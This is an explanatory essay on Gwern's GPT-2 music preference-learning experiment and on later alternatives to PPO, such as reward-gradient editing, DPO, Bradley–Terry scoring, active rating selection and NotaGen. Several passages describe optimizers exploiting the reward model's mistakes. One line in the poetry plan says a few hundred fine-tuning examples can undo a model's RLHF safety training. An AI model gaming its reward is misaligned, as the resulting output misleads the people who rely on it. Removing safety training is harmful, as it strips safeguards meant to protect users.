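All these explanations assume that Gwern's choices followed a pattern that a network could learn. People's choices are noisy even when the question is simple. Ziegler and colleagues found that when two hired labelers each picked the happiest of four continuations, they agreed only 38% of the time, while random picks would agree 25% of the time. Crowdsourcing, which Gwern regretted not trying, would have given him many more ratings, but from people who disagreed with one another and with him.

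Rating alone avoided disagreement between raters, but Gwern's own ratings could still be inconsistent. He could rate for about an hour "before my skull began leaking out my ears". If he did anything else at the same time, even reading, he forgot the first tune before the second had finished.

If Gwern picked the tune he really preferred 80% of the time, no reward model could be expected to predict more than 80% of his choices. Rating the same pairs again, he would give the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If he picked the tune he preferred only 65% of the time, the limit would be 65%, and a reward model that scored 60% would have learned most of what there was to learn. Gwern's script used each tune in a batch only once, to avoid repeated comparisons, so his ratings can't show how consistent he was. He could have estimated this by rating 200 pairs a second time, which would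 have taken about an hour.

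## The replacements Gwern proposed and what became of them

By the end of the project, Gwern wanted to replace most of OpenAI's method. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* he proposed dropping PPO, giving every tune an explicit score, and finding ratings that took less effort to collect than his own. In 2021 or later he added another idea, which needs no reinforcement learning.

### Editing tunes by gradient ascent

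PPO treats the reward model as a black box, using only the score it returns for each tune, which doesn't show which notes to change. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each input number to raise the score fastest. Gwern proposed keeping the reward model fixed and using this gradient to adjust the tune itself, whereas training normally uses gradients to adjust a network on fixed data.

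The program would start from a random or real tune and convert each token into its embedding, the list of 768 numbers that represents it in the small GPT-2. It would then move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score, repeat this many times, and convert the result back into tokens. GPT-2 could then be trained on the improved tunes with ordinary next-token prediction. Since each step can change any part of the text, Gwern also saw uses in fiction. An author could change "Miriam" to "Mary" in one passage, hold that passage fixed, and let the program correct the name everywhere else.

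The main attraction of gradient ascent was speed. Each long PPO run typically produced only one bad example, because once a policy generates a string with the maximum reward, generating others can't increase its reward. If 11 sequences fitted into memory at once, each with a different random start, gradient ascent would probably find several of the reward model's mistakes in one run. Gwern could then rate them all and retrain the reward model.

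Gwern accepted that gradient ascent would exploit the reward model just as PPO had. It also lacks a KL penalty, so something else has to keep the text sensible. He pointed to PPLM, a similar method that Uber published in 2019, which raises both a control network's score for the text and the text's likelihood under GPT-2.

The most serious objection is that the optimized embeddings may not correspond to any text. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and nearly all the space between their embeddings is empty. For example, if each embedding were a single number, the note C might be 0 and the note D might be 1. The reward model might give C a score of 0.3, D a score of 0.6, and the point 0.4, which matches no note, a score of 0.9. Gradient ascent starting from D would then move to 0.4. The nearest note is C, so converting the result back to music would lower the score from 0.6 to 0.3. Gwern knew that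 this problem had spoiled attempts to visualize what text models such as BERT had learned.

Gwern later added a note to his page about a 2023 experiment with NanoGPT, a small GPT implementation, in which straight-through Gumbel-softmax seemed to work. Picking a token at random blocks the gradient, since a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the pick unchanged. Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a weighted blend of token embeddings, with noise added to the weighting so that different draws favour different tokens. In the straight-through version, the reward model scores a real token, but the program calculates the gradient as if it had scored the blend.

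Nel (2025), in *GRADE*, used this technique to train a language model, backpropagating the reward's gradient into the model's weights instead of using PPO's noisy gradient estimates. This keeps Gwern's central idea but improves the generator rather than individual texts.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) is closer to what he described. It uses reward gradients to change the choices of models that fill in masked positions throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The paper also explains why the straight-through trick is imperfect. A reward model gives unreliable scores to blends of tokens because it was trained only on real ones. If it scores real tokens instead, the gradient is inaccurate, and the error grows with the distance between the token and the blend. The paper proposes mixing the two inputs, with a weight that adapts at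 each position.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (June 2026) avoids the conversion. The language model generates text normally, but at uncertain positions the reward model's gradient helps select a real token to insert, which nudges the rest of the text towards a higher reward.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) again raises Gwern's complaint about black boxes. It objects that researchers who use one language model to judge another's writing take a single score per text and discard the information inside the judge. The paper calls for denser rewards, which would have helped with Gwern's tunes, since each was 256 tokens long and earned only one score. Researchers have made the idea workable, but in 2026 they were still presenting it as an alternative to standard practice.

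### Dropping the reward model instead

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is a more widely used replacement for PPO than the ones Gwern proposed. It removes both PPO and the separate reward model. Gwern's *'preference learning' directory*, a bibliography, lists the paper with its subtitle, "Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model".

The derivation starts from the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

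π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If samples A and B answer the same prompt, Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

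P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_A − h_B))), where h_y = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The right side of the formula uses only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so DPO trains the policy directly on the ratings, making the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. Before training, π equals ρ, so both h values are zero and the formula gives every pair even odds. With β at 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises the winner's predicted chance of being chosen to 53%.

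DPO would have suited Gwern's equipment. All his tunes had the same prompt, "X:", so Z cancels for any pair, and training needs no new samples. The directory also lists a project that applied DPO to a model with 0.13 billion parameters, about the size of his. But DPO would have used the same ratings, so it would also have failed if they were too few or too inconsistent, although probably in hours instead of days. It also doesn't produce a separate scorer to pick the best of a hundred new tunes.

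### One scale for every tune

Gwern's other major proposal was to change how the reward model learns. He suspected that a network trained on pairs might merely memorise what distinguished the two tunes in each pair. It could then make inconsistent judgements, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. He proposed first fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the ratings, which would give each tune a score, and then training the network to predict that score from the tune.

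Gwern was partly mistaken about the method he wanted to replace. OpenAI's reward model already gives each sample one score, and the loss compares the scores by subtraction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the canonical design. These scores can't produce a cycle of preferences, because numbers have a fixed order. Gwern was right that pairs use more memory, since the training code has to run the network on both tunes at once. With the 345M model, he could fit only one pair at a time.

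His question about the common scale is better. Suppose tune A beats B and tune C beats D, and there are no other ratings. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predicted result of either comparison, so the ratings can't determine whether A is better than C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states, equivalently, that raising the scores of all responses to one prompt by the same amount doesn't change any preference probability.

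Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes on the order of N log N random comparisons, but reward models are usually trained on only N/2, because each sample appears in only one pair (Sun, Shen and Ton, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). Gwern's 7,429 ratings covered at most 14,858 tunes, and sorting that many would take around 200,000 comparisons even if the listener never made a mistake.

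A network avoids this problem because it calculates every score from features of the tunes, using the same weights. If A and C both return to their opening theme while B and D ramble, weights that put A above B will tend to put C above D, and also A above D. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the network's scores converge on the true ones up to a single constant shared by all items, even if the pairs don't overlap.

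However, the proof offers little reassurance about a dataset as small as Gwern's, because the guaranteed rate of improvement slows as the embedding gains dimensions, and the small GPT-2's embedding has 768 dimensions. The missing accuracy figure would have shown whether his network had learned a general scale or memorised pairs.

Fitting the scores first would also have helped little with the data Gwern had. If each tune appears in only one pair, a Bradley–Terry model with the same prior for every tune gives all winners one score and all losers another. The network would then just learn to tell winners from losers. Sun and colleagues recommend something similar as a simpler alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier on single samples labelled "won" or "lost" and use its log-odds as the reward. Gwern suggested separating the scores further by including the network's own estimates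 in the fit, but those contain no new information about what he liked.

Sun and colleagues also give a reason to compare unrelated tunes, which Gwern regretted doing. They show that pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters choose correctly more often. In one example, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct choices from 67% to 78%.

### Choosing which pairs to rate

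Explicit scores can also show where a rating would help most. Gwern's script paired tunes at random. He proposed instead fitting a Bayesian model that gives each tune a range of plausible scores. The program would take the tune with the highest average and draw one plausible score for each of the others. The listener would compare the leader with the tune whose drawn score was highest, and the program would update the scores and repeat. This concentrates the ratings on tunes that might be the best. Gwern had once used the method to rank mineral waters in a blind tasting.

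One drawback is that the scores drift. The model fixes the average score at zero, so an old tune's score falls as newer tunes improve. Gwern thought regular retraining would handle this, or that a few fixed tunes could serve as a reference point.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues reported large savings from a related approach at Google DeepMind. They tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and added 100 small networks to its reward model, each starting from different random weights. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote 16 responses, and the program chose the pair, out of 120 possible, on which the small networks' predictions varied most.

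One of their prompts is to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers is "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."; the reward model would learn almost nothing about sentiment from a choice between those two.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000 choices between the original model's responses. The selection of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues also updated both models after every 64 choices, whereas Gwern waited for a whole round. Earlier systems that updated continuously had improved for a while and then deteriorated, much as Gwern's runs had. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented this. The team also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO does, but couldn't make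 that approach competitive.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback made the choices and judged the results in place of people. It chose at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the learning system assumed. A tired or distracted listener doesn't follow that formula. The 1,000-fold saving at a million choices is extrapolated from the measured curves.

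The tenfold figure therefore can't be applied to a 124M music model. But a program that selected samples by uncertainty would have skipped many of the ones Gwern auto-rated, once the reward model had learned to recognise broken and looping tunes.

### Cheaper ratings

Gwern thought the public might provide for free the millions of ratings that he couldn't make or buy. AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure that ran on GPT-2, recorded more than 100 million turns in its first two months. When OpenAI opened its music generator MuseNet, visitors composed 38,000 samples in a day. Even a few thousand visitors rating a dozen pairs each would have multiplied his data several times over.

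He was right that people would do this. Sun and colleagues write that the LLM Arena, where the public chooses between the answers of competing chatbots, had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

He also considered making comparisons without any listeners. A program would generate a million bad tunes from random characters, simple statistical models and older neural networks, then pair them with real folk tunes and always mark the real tune as better. He could rank the real tunes against one another by popularity. After training on these pairs, the reward model would need fewer human ratings, but it might learn to recognise machine-made tunes instead of good ones. Gwern worried that a reward model trained only on pairs that the human tune won might give a generator no useful feedback.

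Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They first trained reward models on millions of comparisons built from public data, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and vandalised Wikipedia pages that editors had restored. They then trained the models on smaller sets of preferences about other things, such as summaries. With 500 pairs in the second stage, the pretraining clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones.

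Askell and colleagues also tried Gwern's idea of comparing human text with a model's imitation. Training on these pairs transferred better than training on human-only pairs to two tasks that contained machine-written text. But simple good-or-bad labels worked better in pretraining than full rankings, by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs. They suspect that a network that has learned one detailed ranking must unlearn it before it can learn another. The weaker result for full rankings counts against Gwern's plan to rank every source of tunes from worst to best.

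Gwern's model was about an eighth of the size at which they saw a benefit. But he would have both pretrained and used it on folk tunes, a much smaller jump than from Wikipedia edits to summaries, so it might have worked anyway.

### Ranked options as training text

In 2021 or later, Gwern added a proposal based on the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that turns reinforcement learning into text prediction. The method trains a model on sequences that begin with the reward they earned. To get good behaviour, the user writes a high reward and lets the model continue.

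Gwern adapted this to preferences by writing the ranked options into the training text. In his example, an enchanted frog asks the player of a text adventure for a kiss. The scene is followed by the word "COMPLETION:" and a numbered list of options, best first. Option 1 agrees to the kiss, option 2 stamps on the frog, option 3 complains about McDonald's fries, and option 4 is gibberish. GPT trains on thousands of such lists by predicting the next token as usual. For a new scene, the program adds "COMPLETION:" and "1.", and the model writes what it predicts is the top choice. The model can also rank two options by comparing the probability of the list in each order.

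Training the model directly on ranked samples removes the reward model, PPO and the collapses. It still needs data, and Gwern didn't know how much, or whether the models that hobbyists could run were large enough to learn what the ranks mean. Pairs are also a poor fit because the winner of two bad tunes gets the same "1." as the best of two hundred, so a model trained on pairs may learn that "1." means only slightly less bad. With enough overlapping comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores could replace the ranks.

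The proposal reverses one of Gwern's earlier judgements. When he explained why he had turned to preference learning, he doubted that a model trained on rated text would write better if prompted with "5 stars:", because quality is subtler than genre or authorship.

By 2023 he was ready to try almost exactly that with poetry. He sketched how he would approach the failed project again:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on a small collection of excellent poems. A few hundred examples could reportedly undo the safety training that RLHF had given a model, so they might also undo the harm he thought RLHF had done to its creativity.
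2. If that failed, fine-tune it on poems that each begin with a quality rating, and ask for the highest rating.
3. If it rated poems well but still wrote poor ones, use it to rate the Project Gutenberg and Poetry Foundation collections, and train a model on the result.
4. Only then rate new poems by hand and feed them back into the training.

In 2019 Gwern had started with hand ratings. Here they come last, after a much larger model has done most of the work.

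### Preferences without a listener

The closest successor to Gwern's music experiment, *NotaGen* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used no human ratings in training. It trained a model with 516 million parameters, about four times the size of Gwern's, to write classical scores in ABC notation. The model learned first from 1.6 million pieces and then from 8,948 classical works by 152 composers, with each work labelled by period, composer and instruments.

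The preferences came from CLaMP 2, a network built for searching music collections, which converts a piece into a list of numbers representing its style and structure. NotaGen generated about 100 pieces for each of 112 prompts, such as Baroque keyboard music by Bach. Wang and colleagues scored each piece by its similarity to the average of the real works that matched its prompt. They then used DPO to train NotaGen to prefer pieces from the top tenth over pieces from the bottom tenth, paired at random. They ran this process three times.

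When Wang and colleagues used plain DPO, the winners' probability dropped and the music got worse. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The researchers switched to DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty whenever a winner becomes less probable than it was under the original model.

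After three rounds of tuning, NotaGen's average similarity score had risen from 0.57 to 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the real works. Its share of bars with the wrong length had fallen from 0.27% to 0.18%. In MuPT, another ABC model tuned in the same way, that share rose from 0.8% to 4.7%. The NotaGen paper attributes the rise to MuPT's token list, which can merge a note's pitch and length into one token, whereas NotaGen writes single characters. Gwern's GPT-2 also used merged tokens.

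In the listening tests, 92 people from music colleges compared pieces written for the same prompt, with the option of stating no preference. The tuned version won more votes than the untuned one for NotaGen, MuPT and a third model that writes MIDI. Real compositions beat all three models, though NotaGen came closest. Each test collected at least 35 responses, far fewer than Gwern's 210, and a model needs about 24 of 35 votes to be clearly ahead. But the listeners had not supplied the training preferences, so these tests avoid the circularity of OpenAI's. Tuning also made NotaGen slightly worse at predicting real music, even though listeners preferred the tuned output, which supports Gwern's original complaint that prediction is a poor measure of quality.

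Wang and colleagues warn that the scoring may be unreliable for broken pieces, so the model must already write competently before this stage. The scoring also rewards resemblance to existing works, whereas Gwern had wanted a model that learned which tunes he liked. A copy of a typical Bach prelude would score very well unless a separate check removed it.
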